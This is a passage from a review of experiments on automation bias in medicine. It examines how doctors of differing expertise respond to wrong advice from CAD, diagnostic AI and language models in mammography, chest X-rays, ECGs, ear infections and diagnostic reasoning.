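The earlier trial is better suited to comparing strong and weak readers. Its 50 readers each read the same 180 cases, including 60 cancers, once with CAD and once without. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed the trial's data to test whether CAD helped some readers and hindered others, even though its average effect was zero.

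They scored each reader's skill from her decisions without CAD:

skill = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A reader who recalls 80% of women with cancer and 25% of healthy women scores 0.55. Recalling women at random scores 0, and a perfect reader scores 1. The 50 readers ranged from 0.37 to 0.76. The researchers measured a cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it without CAD. They then estimated the chance that a reader of a given skill would recall a cancer of a given difficulty with and without CAD, and took the difference.

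The estimates suggested that CAD helped weaker readers with easy cancers and hindered the best readers with hard ones. The researchers checked this against the readers' actual decisions by dividing both readers and cancers into two groups. The 44 less skilled readers' sensitivity rose by 1.6 percentage points, from about 90%, on the 45 easier cancers. The six most skilled readers' sensitivity fell by 14.5 points, from about 40%, on the 15 harder cancers. The less skilled readers had recalled 29% of these harder cancers without CAD, so the most skilled readers did no better with CAD than the others had done without it.

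Missing marks are a plausible explanation for the loss. The software had correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only four of the 15 harder ones. A missing mark might have reassured a highly skilled reader about a harder cancer she would otherwise have recalled. A weaker reader would have missed most of the harder cancers anyway, so she had fewer correct answers to lose. However, when the researchers looked separately at correctly and incorrectly marked cancers, they found no significant effect on the best readers in either group, so they have not shown that missing marks caused the loss.

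The estimate of this loss also comes from only six readers. Without CAD, they made 36 correct decisions out of 89 on the harder cancers, so a fall of 14.5 percentage points is about 13 decisions. The 95% confidence interval is 3.4 to 25.7 points, which is too narrow because the researchers chose where to divide the readers and cancers after seeing where the effect appeared.

A further problem is that Povyakalo and colleagues picked the best readers using the same unaided decisions that they then used as the baseline. Some of the top six had probably been a little lucky on those readings, so their scores would have tended to fall the second time with or without CAD. The researchers think this had little influence, because readers' skill scores were not significantly correlated with their sensitivity. But the correlation only narrowly missed significance (p = 0.08), and sensitivity is one component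 of the skill score. It would be better to rank readers on one set of films and measure the effect of CAD on another.

The trial's researchers had found no evidence that CAD affected able and less able readers differently. The reanalysis therefore justifies testing whether CAD worsens the best readers' performance most, but does not yet establish that it does.

### Wrong ratings from a supposed AI system

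Newer software can rate the whole mammogram instead of only marking areas on it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from a normal result to a probable cancer and guides what happens to the patient next. A suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system, appeared beside each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

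The researchers divided the radiologists into three groups by experience. The least experienced group had read mammograms for an average of five months, the middle group for 13 months and the most experienced for nearly 11 years, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Loss in points | Share of correct answers lost |
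|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 | 75% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 | 69% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 | 45% |

These figures don't directly measure whether experts checked more. By the other two measures, the very experienced radiologists did better. Their accuracy fell 23 percentage points less than the inexperienced group's when the suggestions were wrong, and their lead over that group grew from less than 3 points with correct suggestions to 26 with wrong ones. Even so, they misjudged more than half of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, rating between five and six correctly on average, compared with between two and three for the inexperienced radiologists.

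The moderately experienced group did only slightly better than the inexperienced one. Its members averaged 5.4 years in radiology, and the inexperienced group 2.8, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023). Most of that time can't have been spent on mammograms, so extra experience in general radiology seems to have helped little.

Nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, so the baseline was how well readers did with correct ones. Correct suggestions probably help novices more, which may partly explain the experts' smaller loss. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, found evidence in several studies that novices benefit more, although many of those studies had only one reader at a given level of experience. In one of the larger studies, which tested readers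 on finding lung nodules, AI raised the sensitivity of those with less than five years' experience to about the level of those with ten or more.

The same thing may have happened here, since all three groups were about equally accurate when the suggestions were right. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 55% of the mammograms correctly on their own and the very experienced ones 75%, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 35 and 30 points, so experience gave hardly any protection. If their unaided accuracy would have been closer, experience gave more protection.

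Some more direct evidence suggests that novices deferred more. When the suggested rating was too high, the inexperienced group had an average bias score of 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced group and 1.2 for the very experienced one. Diagnostic Imaging also reports that the inexperienced radiologists rated the system's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own at two. Someone who believes the system is that much more accurate has a sensible reason to defer to it, particularly after seeing ten correct suggestions in a row.

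That opening run probably increased trust in all the groups, though readers also come to trust real software because it is usually right. The error rate afterwards was less realistic, because it was certainly higher than readers would face in practice. A reader who notices that the system is wrong on three mammograms in ten should become suspicious, and an expert is more likely to notice. If the software were wrong on only one in a hundred, an expert would have fewer chances to learn that it makes mistakes, so the experiment could overstate how well experts resist a rare error.

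The researchers also invented the incorrect suggestions. Real software tends to fail on particular kinds of mammogram, and R2 ImageChecker failed mostly on cancers that readers also found hard to detect. If the invented mistakes fell on clearer mammograms, experts would have spotted them more easily than real ones.

Only five of the radiologists were very experienced, but the 26-point difference between them and the inexperienced group is unlikely to be due to chance, because the standard deviations within the groups were 9 and 14 points. A bigger concern is that these five may not be typical of experts elsewhere.

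Competent readers can also disagree about the right BI-RADS category. Even with correct suggestions, the very experienced radiologists gave a different rating from the reference answer on 18% of mammograms. A radiologist torn between two neighbouring categories can reasonably let a usually accurate system decide, and some of the resulting "errors" would make little difference to the patient. Others would matter, because different ratings of the same image can lead to a biopsy for one woman and reassurance for another, as *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* points out. But reasonable disagreement can hardly explain the whole fall from 82% to 45%, because it would also have lowered the 82% figure.

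### Experienced readers using commercial AI

A British experiment avoided two of these problems by using real software and measuring how readers did without it. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, tested ten readers from the NHS screening programme with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers first worked unaided. Six weeks later they used a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas and scored each out of 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the final test set had 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the AI had missed. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI.

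This is good evidence that even readers with long experience make omission errors. The study had no inexperienced group, so it can't show whether experience reduced the loss.

The readers did better with AI on healthy women whose mammograms the software had wrongly marked, with specificity rising from 21% to 39%. One possible explanation is that low scores from the AI reassured them much as a missing mark would. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when working unaided, but only two did so with the AI, which had given its own marks scores of 35 or less. The readers may also have become less willing to recall anyone by the second round, which would explain part of the lost sensitivity too.

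Cameras recorded where the readers looked, which gives some evidence about whether they checked the images themselves. On the cancers the AI had missed, readers' eyes settled on the image slightly less often with AI (0.44 times a second compared with 0.47) and for slightly less time (0.54 seconds compared with 0.56). These differences are tiny beside the 32-point fall in sensitivity. Perhaps readers looked at many of these cancers and dismissed them, which would fit Alberdi's second explanation. But an average over the whole reading could easily hide a failure to look at one small area.

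In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI support spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer more accurately overall. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2025), the 12 participants had four to 32 years' experience and took about as long per case with AI as without it. Looking less at the rest of the breast can be efficient, but it would be risky when the cancer is in an area the software has not marked.

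Readers may also resist wrong advice more often than they follow it. In a Milan study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists given deliberately wrong AI recommendations followed them in about a third of cases. The researchers counted changed decisions, so the radiologists had already formed a view before they saw the advice.

How much these errors matter in practice depends on how often the software misses a cancer and how much it helps the rest of the time. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomised 105,934 women, readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two people. Sánchez also reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. Interval cancers are found between screening rounds and would include many of the cancers that readers missed, so any extra omission errors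 did not outweigh the benefit. However, the trial compared two ways of organising screening, not readers with different amounts of experience.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a recent simulation with radiology residents. Misleading AI output nearly halved early-stage residents' accuracy on cancers. Advanced residents, who had completed a breast imaging rotation, did about as well with misleading output as with correct output. On cancers, they chose the right next step for the patient 88% of the time with correct output and 96% with misleading output, but the difference was not statistically significant.

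Almost complete protection after a single rotation would be hard to reconcile with the results from Dratsch's team in Cologne, where moderately experienced radiologists had read mammograms for an average of 13 months and still lost 56.5 points. Chance may explain part of the difference. The residents' percentages are all multiples of four, as they would be if each were based on only 25 decisions, and the change from 88% to 96% would then be just two decisions. The tasks also differed, because a resident can choose the right next step without choosing the exact BI-RADS category. With correct output, the early-stage residents chose the right next step for 92% of the cancers but the right category for only 44%. Some of the apparent resistance to bad advice may therefore depend on which answer researchers count.

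## Specialists and less experienced doctors given the same wrong advice

Doctors in many specialties look at chest X-rays, but radiologists have far more training and practice in reading them. An emergency physician may know as much medicine as a radiologist but be much worse at judging a faint shadow behind the heart. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) used this difference in *Do as AI say* to test whether task expertise helps doctors reject wrong advice.

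### Chest X-rays with two wrong diagnoses in eight

The study included 138 radiologists and 127 internal or emergency physicians from US and Canadian hospitals, including residents. Each doctor judged eight cases online, with an X-ray, a short patient history and advice that gave findings and a diagnosis. Six of the diagnoses were right and two were wrong, with plausible false findings to support them. The cases with wrong diagnoses were chosen at random for each doctor. Some doctors read that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist, although human experts had written all of it. The doctors rated the advice, then either accepted the diagnosis or replaced it with their own.

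Gaube and colleagues report how far each group's accuracy fell with wrong advice, and how many doctors rejected both wrong diagnoses or neither. The rest must have rejected exactly one, so we can work out each group's average accuracy.

| | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice | Loss in points | Rejected neither wrong diagnosis | Rejected both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 90.5% | 50.4% | 40.1 | 27.5% | 28.3% |
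| Internal and emergency physicians | 75.3% | 37.8% | 37.5 | 41.7% | 17.3% |

The radiologists were 15 points more accurate than the other doctors when the advice was right and 13 points more accurate when it was wrong, so wrong advice reduced their accuracy slightly more. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch's team, by contrast, the experts' lead was several times larger when the advice was wrong.

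However, the loss in points is a misleading measure here because nobody read the X-rays without advice. A doctor was scored as correct if she accepted right advice or rejected wrong advice. A doctor who accepted all advice would therefore score 100% with right advice and 0% with wrong advice, a loss of 100 points, while one who rejected all advice would appear to gain 100. The loss mostly reflects how readily doctors accept any advice, and the two groups were much alike in this.

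Task expertise made doctors much better at choosing which advice to accept, but no more reluctant to accept advice. Radiologists accepted 90% of the right diagnoses and 50% of the wrong ones, a gap of about 41 points. The other doctors accepted 75% and 62%, a gap of only 13 points. Radiologists may have chosen better simply because they read X-rays better. A radiologist who gives advice as much weight as an emergency physician does will still catch more mistakes if her own reading is more often right.

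The scoring was also generous. Any rejection of a wrong diagnosis counted as correct, even if the doctor replaced it with another wrong one.

Gaube and colleagues call the doctors who rejected neither wrong diagnosis "susceptible" and conclude that individuals vary widely. But each doctor saw only two wrong diagnoses, so much of that variation could be luck. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of rejecting each wrong diagnosis, about 25% would reject neither and 25% would reject both, which is close to what happened.

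Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when they believed it came from AI, while the other doctors' ratings showed no clear difference between sources. The supposed source had no significant effect on either group's accuracy, so a radiologist who says she is sceptical of AI may accept its mistakes as readily as a colleague's. Doctors in both groups were less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their correct ones, which suggests some accepted advice they had doubts about.

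Wrong advice was especially damaging in two cases where the abnormality was behind the heart or at the top of the lungs. Doctors often miss disease in these places, so they need to know to look there whatever the advice says. In another case, overlapping ribs could look like a nodule, and doctors could have found the real problems by zooming in and adjusting the contrast. The study did not report who used the zoom and contrast tools, so it doesn't show whether radiologists checked more than other doctors.

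The doctors took part for a chance to win a raffle, the task was meant to last 10 to 15 minutes, and no patient depended on their answers. Both groups were young, with 72% of participants aged 25 to 34, so the results mostly compare specialties early in doctors' careers.

### Electrocardiograms with a wrong computer reading

Doctors have worked with automated readings of electrocardiograms (ECGs) for decades, because many machines print a suggested diagnosis on the heart tracing. In *Computer decision support as a source of interpretation error*, Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003) asked 30 internal medicine residents to read ECGs with and without the computer's interpretation. When the computer was wrong, the residents made the same mistake about two thirds of the time if they saw its interpretation and about one third of the time if they did not. So they would have made about half of these mistakes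 without seeing it.

Bond and colleagues (2018), in *Automation bias in medicine*, compared cardiology fellows (qualified doctors training in heart disease) with doctors outside cardiology. A wrong automated diagnosis reduced the fellows' accuracy by about 43% and the other doctors' by about 59%. This suggests that the fellows deferred less, though their accuracy still fell substantially.

However, if these figures are the share of its correct answers that each group lost, both groups may have made about the same number of extra mistakes, depending on their starting accuracy. For example, if the fellows started at 80% and the other doctors at 60%, accuracy in both groups would have fallen by about 35 percentage points.

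### A bias score that falls with experience

A Swedish experiment on ear infections has the same problem but reports enough detail to resolve it. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 medical students and doctors working or training in general practice. Participants classified each eardrum as normal, acutely infected, or having fluid behind it without acute infection. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, with probabilities they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had made up the probabilities, which favoured the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and a wrong one for three.

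The automation-bias score covers cases in which the participant was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the number of right answers that participants abandoned after seeing the advice, divided by the number they kept, so a score of 1 means they abandoned half. In the whole sample, they abandoned 174 and kept 148, a score of 1.2.

| | Right on the three photographs, unaided | Right with wrong advice | Loss in points | Automation-bias score |
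|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | 18 | 1.4 |
| Doctors, up to 5 years | 40% | 24% | 16 | 1.2 |
| Doctors, 6–10 years | 42% | 27% | 15 | 1.1 |
| Doctors, 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | 20 | 0.9 |

The score falls steadily with experience, but the most experienced doctors' score of 0.9 still means that they gave up about 47% of their right answers, compared with about 58% for students. Their accuracy on the three photographs fell by 20 points, the largest loss of any group, because they had more right answers to begin with. Hedman and colleagues nevertheless write that these doctors were not misled by wrong suggestions.

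The students' score may also exaggerate how much they deferred. They were right 35% of the time on these photographs, about what they would get by guessing among the three possible answers. Many of their right answers were therefore probably guesses, which they had no good reason to defend. Some participants would also have changed their answers anyway on a second look. Even when the AI agreed with a right answer, participants switched to a wrong one 9% of the time.

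The experienced doctors also made better use of good advice. When they had been wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer about 60% of the time, compared with about 48% for students. Like the radiologists who accepted more right diagnoses and fewer wrong ones, they were more open to correction and less easily misled. But this finding rests on three misleading photographs, which participants already found harder than the rest, and on 34 doctors in the most experienced group.

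### Autism referrals and tumour cells

*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, a preprint by Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), reports a much larger difference. They asked 21 clinicians and trainees to read case notes about children and decide whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. Each participant read four cases, two of them with software that underlined relevant behaviours and suggested a diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, participants who had finished medical training were right 67% of the time and trainees were never right. When the suggestion was correct, trainees were right 69% of the time, compared with 56% for those who had finished training.

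Leroy and colleagues take this to mean that experience suppresses automation bias but makes clinicians more likely to ignore valid advice. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but there were only ten decisions with a wrong suggestion, four by trainees and six by trained clinicians. Six of the ten concerned a child whose notes still contained, by mistake, a sentence saying that the child had autism. Excluding that case leaves two decisions by trainees, both wrong, and two by trained clinicians, both right. The result is therefore very weak evidence that experience protects doctors.

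Rosbach and colleagues, whose pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images, offer a better measure of how far experience changes the weight that people give to advice. They had each expert's first estimate, the AI's estimate and the expert's final one, and calculated a reliance score:

reliance = distance moved from the first estimate ÷ (distance moved + distance left to the AI's estimate)

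The reliance score measures how far a pathologist moved from her first estimate towards the AI's, where 0 means she ignored the AI and 1 means she adopted its answer. If she first estimated 20%, saw the AI's estimate of 40% and settled on 30%, her score would be 0.5. The average was 0.51.

After adjusting for how confident participants felt, reliance on the AI fell by 0.06 with each step up in experience (under 5 years, 5–10, 10–15 and over 15), a difference of 0.18 between the least and most experienced. Only two of the 28 participants had under five years' experience, so the estimate is weak evidence about beginners. Limiting participants to ten seconds per image raised average reliance from 0.48 to 0.54, about enough to offset one step up in experience. A senior pathologist in a hurry may therefore rely on the AI as much as a less experienced colleague with time to think.

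Relying less on the AI helps only when the AI is wrong, and the AI improved these experts' estimates on average. It was less helpful near the 25% threshold that a sample must reach for a common type of DNA test. Participants followed the AI across that threshold 67 times, and 38 of those changes took them from the correct side to the wrong one.

### When radiologists take too little advice

Experts can also lose accuracy by giving good advice too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays and estimate the probability that the patient had each of several abnormalities. The radiologists did this with and without first seeing an AI system's estimates. The researchers compared the radiologists' estimates with the combined judgement of five experienced chest radiologists.

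The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying it. Seeing the AI's predictions moved their probabilities about 18% closer to the AI's, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Giving them the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their error by 4%.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner who combines both sources of evidence correctly. They worked with odds, the probability that an abnormality is present divided by the probability that it is absent. Their model is:

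log odds after advice = b × (log of the AI's evidence) + d × (log odds from the radiologist's own reading)

The AI's evidence is the factor by which its prediction should multiply the odds. For an ideal reasoner, b and d are both 1. In the best-fitting model, the estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.87 for d, so the radiologists gave the AI about a quarter of the weight it deserved. If the AI's prediction should have multiplied the odds by eight, they multiplied them by only about 1.7. Agarwal and colleagues call this "automation neglect".

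Neglect alone can't explain why the AI did not help. Someone who gives good evidence too little weight should still improve a little, because she moves in the right direction but not far enough. The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image.

Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow, judges it harmless and puts the probability of disease at 10%. The AI's estimate is 30%. That is high for a typical patient, so she raises her own estimate. But the AI's estimate may reflect the same shadow, which she has already considered. A prediction of only 30% for an image with a visible shadow might even be a reason to lower her estimate. The radiologists tended to raise their estimates when the AI gave probabilities between 20% and 60%, where the ideal reasoner would have lowered them.

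As a result, the AI helped when it predicted with high confidence that an abnormality was absent, and did harm when its prediction was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure on their own and hindered those who had been rightly confident that nothing was wrong. These gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

Unlike that account, the main finding does not depend on the model. It held when the researchers defined the right answer in other ways and when they paid some of the radiologists for accuracy. All the radiologists had seen 50 example predictions and information about the AI's performance beforehand, so they had reason to take its predictions seriously.

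A difference between the tasks may help explain why radiologists gave AI too little weight in this experiment, while those in Gaube's accepted half of the wrong diagnoses. In Gaube's experiment, a complete diagnosis came with the X-ray, and the doctor could accept it with one click. Agarwal's radiologists had to put a number on each abnormality themselves, so they could follow the AI's advice only in part.

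Giving advice too little weight does not prevent large errors either. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed 140 radiologists from the same experiment. The radiologists' error grew by 17 points when the AI's probability was more than 80 points from the correct one, but shrank by less than one point when the AI was within 20 points. AI errors of more than 80 points were rare, occurring in 371 readings compared with 176,130 in the most accurate group.

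None of this shows that greater expertise makes doctors fail to use more good advice, since Agarwal's experiment had no group of less expert doctors for comparison. Gaube's radiologists accepted more correct advice than the other doctors did, and the experienced Swedish doctors were more willing than students to let the AI correct them. Only the autism study, which was very small, suggests that more expert doctors make less use of good advice.

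### Whether explanations expose a biased model

An explanation might help a doctor decide how much weight to give a prediction. If software highlights the part of an X-ray that led to its diagnosis, she can see whether that part is relevant. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judge what had caused it. They deliberately biased some of the AI models, for example to diagnose pneumonia because a patient was old.

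Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. Biased AI predictions lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points when shown alone and by about 9 when shown with a highlighted image as an explanation. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the explanations did little or nothing to help clinicians notice that the model was using the wrong evidence.

One possible reason is that interpreting the highlighting also takes skill. A radiologist might find it strange that a diagnosis of pneumonia depends on an area outside the lungs, whereas a hospital physician may only notice that the software has marked something. The participants were not specialists in reading X-rays, so the result may not apply to radiologists.

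Specialists can follow wrong advice even when they can see what produced it. In Rosbach's study, pathology experts saw which cells the AI had detected and still changed some correct answers to match its wrong advice. The autism software underlined the sentences behind its suggestion. All the trainees who received a wrong suggestion reached the wrong decision, although they were too few to prove much.

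### Years of practice or skill at the task

Doctors usually gain skill at a task as they gain years of practice, so most of these experiments can't separate the two. Gaube and colleagues come closest, because they recorded years of experience within each specialty. Radiologists with more years of experience were more accurate, but years made no difference among internal and emergency physicians. We would expect this if years help only when a doctor spends them practising the task. However, this result covers all eight cases, most of which came with correct advice. Neither years nor any other characteristic measured predicted who would accept both wrong diagnoses, though two wrong diagnoses per doctor provided little data for finding such a pattern.

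Years of experience also failed to predict how AI affected individual radiologists in the analysis by Yu and colleagues. Those with more than six years' experience benefited no more or less than the others, and neither a specialty in chest imaging nor previous use of AI tools made a difference. More surprisingly, a radiologist's accuracy without AI did not predict the effect either. The better readers were still more accurate with AI only because they started out more accurate.

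This analysis measured each radiologist's skill on one set of cases and the effect of AI on another, unlike the reanalysis that found CAD most harmful to the best mammogram readers. When the researchers used the same cases for both, they found a strong but false link between poor unaided performance and benefit from AI.

Either kind of expertise could still protect doctors despite Yu's result, which averages the effects of right and wrong predictions. Compared with a weaker colleague, a skilled radiologist could gain less from accurate predictions and lose less from inaccurate ones, yet show the same average effect. The study also included only radiologists, so its participants differed less in task skill than radiologists and emergency physicians do.

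The ear-infection study grouped people by years of clinical work, not by how many ears they had examined. Medical students, who had recently completed a course on ear, nose and throat medicine, were about as accurate on their own as doctors with up to five years' experience (64% and 61%), but they had a higher automation-bias score. General clinical experience could give doctors some confidence to keep a right answer, beyond their skill at the task. However, the students did slightly worse on the three photographs that mattered, and the difference in automation-bias scores was small.

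The evidence suggests that skill at the task protects doctors more than years of practice do. The clearest differences were between doctors who specialise in a task, such as reading chest X-rays or ECGs, and those who do not. Differences by years of practice alone were smaller or absent. But the specialists had also practised for longer, at least in Gaube's experiment, where radiologists averaged about seven years and the other doctors between four and six. None of these studies compared, for example, third-year radiology residents with emergency physicians who had practised for 25 years. If task skill is what matters, the residents should reject more of the wrong diagnoses.

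## Physicians checking advice from language models and other recent AI

In most of these experiments the advice was brief, such as a diagnosis, a probability or a highlighted image. A language model such as ChatGPT can respond to a whole written case with several diagnoses and reasons for each, so its mistakes may come with a persuasive argument. Some researchers therefore train doctors in AI before testing them. This training is a different safeguard from medical expertise. It can teach doctors that language models sometimes state false things fluently, but they need medical knowledge to see that a diagnosis doesn't fit the patient.

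### ChatGPT advice with errors in half the cases

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues at Lahore University of Management Sciences and several Pakistani medical institutions tested 44 physicians for *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult conventional reference sources and choose whether to open a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o for each case. A randomly selected half of the physicians received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

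MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, describes the planted errors as subtle but clinically significant mistakes that trained doctors should be able to identify. Under the scoring it sets out, a physician earned a point for each of three plausible diagnoses, a point for each correct finding for or against them, and up to three points for the next steps. The physician then chose the most likely diagnosis, earning 18 points for the most accurate answer or 9 for a reasonable alternative. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each came from.

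An earlier plan, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave the final diagnosis at most two points, so the later scoring depends much more on whether the physician reached the right diagnosis. The diagnosis arguably matters most to a patient, but under the later scoring one wrong choice can greatly lower the score for a case.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Raw difference in points | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
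|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 | 14.0 (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Final diagnosis only | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 | 18.3 (10.0 to 26.6) |

*Average scores in the preprint of the 2025 trial. The second row is a share of the available points, so it includes half credit for reasonable alternatives.*

These averages probably understate the harm from a wrong recommendation, because half of the recommendations in the flawed group were sound. If the errors did not lower scores on the other three cases, physicians lost about 23 points on each flawed case before adjustment and 28 after it. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. The errors can't have misled the rest, so the unadjusted loss among those who did consult it was perhaps 33 points per flawed case.

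Scores also varied more in the group with flawed advice (standard deviation 30.5 points, versus 19.7). We would expect this if the errors made some answers much worse and did not affect others.

However, none of the physicians worked without ChatGPT, so we can't tell whether they would have done better without it. They scored 73% with partly wrong advice and 85% with error-free advice, but that gap could mean that the wrong advice lowered scores, that the error-free advice raised them, or both.

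The missing group also makes it hard to say why physicians went wrong. The researchers expected trained doctors to be able to spot the planted errors, but they couldn't show that these doctors were able to without their unaided answers to the same cases. Some physicians may have had the necessary knowledge but failed to use it, like the UCSF pharmacist with the Septra order, while others may not have known the right diagnosis.

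The trial also didn't include medical students or other novices, so it can't show whether medical expertise reduced the loss. The main results don't separate physicians by years of practice. Physicians with only provisional registration could take part, so the sample may have included recent graduates, but 22 physicians per group would have been too few to compare juniors and seniors precisely.

### What a course on AI can do

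The trial is evidence that wrong advice can still mislead physicians who have had 20 hours of AI training. Every participant had completed the training, so the trial does not show whether untrained physicians would have done worse with the same recommendations. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, another randomised trial, has the same limitation, since its 60 physicians had also all trained in AI.

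Warning doctors about automation errors may help modestly. In Skitka's experiments, students who learned about omission and commission errors beforehand obeyed about a third fewer false prompts. But doctors can't tell from a general warning which recommendation is false. A doctor who learns that a model is wrong in one case out of ten might trust all of its advice a little less. She would then reject some of the nine good recommendations along with the bad one, and could easily become less accurate.

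A course on AI would probably do more good if it persuaded doctors to reach their own diagnosis before looking at the model's. They could then compare the two, though how useful the comparison was would depend on how much medicine they knew. AI training could therefore help doctors use their medical expertise, but it couldn't replace it.

Researchers could separate the effects of medical expertise and AI training by giving the same AI course to people with different amounts of medical knowledge. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise that would suit the novices in such a study. Second-year medical students attended a lecture on the capabilities and limits of AI, then used a web application with a built-in chatbot. If senior doctors attended the same lecture and received the same wrong advice as the students, any difference in how much accuracy the two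 groups lost could not be due to the lecture.

### Warning lights from other language models

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to show doctors which recommendations to doubt. They randomised 72 physicians. The eligibility rules on Clinical Trials Finder required at least ten hours of AI training. The physicians again worked through six cases and could consult recommendations, this time from ChatGPT-5.1. For every physician, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

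One group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, which was meant to give physicians a realistic idea of how far to trust it. For each case, this group also saw a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic light. The researchers produced the rating by averaging the output of three language models from different families. DecenTrialz's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the registry entry, gives a red light for low confidence as an example.

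Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The cues probably helped, though the benefit could have been very small. The 2026 trial cannot show what share of the loss from wrong advice the cues prevented, because nobody in it received entirely error-free advice. The 14-point loss in the 2025 trial is not a suitable substitute, because that trial used a different version of ChatGPT.

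The gain doesn't show that physicians checked more, either. A red light could have made a physician reason through the case again, or it could have made her discard the recommendation without further thought. In the second case, she would have switched from relying on ChatGPT to relying on the three models behind the light. Green lights may also have contributed by encouraging physicians to accept sound advice that they would otherwise have doubted.

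These possibilities have very different consequences when a cue is wrong. A red light on a sound recommendation might lead a physician to abandon a correct diagnosis, and a green light on a mistaken recommendation could reassure her, as an unmarked mammogram reassures a reader. The overall difference of 7.6 points covers both accurate and inaccurate cues, so it doesn't show how physicians responded to the inaccurate ones.

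Inaccurate cues may also have been rarer in the trial than they would be in a hospital. The researchers inserted the errors into ChatGPT's answers themselves, so there was no particular reason for the three other language models to rate those errors highly. But a model's own mistakes may come from gaps or errors in medical texts that other models were also trained on. If all three then rated the mistaken answer highly, the physician would see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis, and this apparent second opinion would make it more convincing.

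Averaging can also hide useful information. Hypothetical ratings of 95, 90 and 25 have the same average as three ratings of 70, but the 25 may mean that one model found a serious error, which a doctor would want to know about.

The team expected less experienced physicians to show more automation bias and to benefit more from the cues. If they were right, the cues would partly make up for missing medical knowledge. The overall gain of 7.6 points can't confirm this, because it could come from everyone improving a little or from the less experienced physicians improving a lot.

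### Dermatologists who read the cited evidence

A citation lets doctors check the evidence themselves instead of trusting another machine, as they must with a traffic light. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested whether citations help. They also recorded doctors' answers without help, which the Lahore trials did not.

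A system called CORA searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, then uses a language model to choose an answer and cite the passages behind it. In a study of CORA, 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and its sources, rated whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answer. The researchers did not tell them that some of CORA's answers were wrong. The language model had made these mistakes itself; the researchers had not planted them.

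Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA, and only one of the 46 physicians did worse. Chanda and colleagues also report counts that let us work out the results separately for cases where CORA was right and cases where it was wrong.

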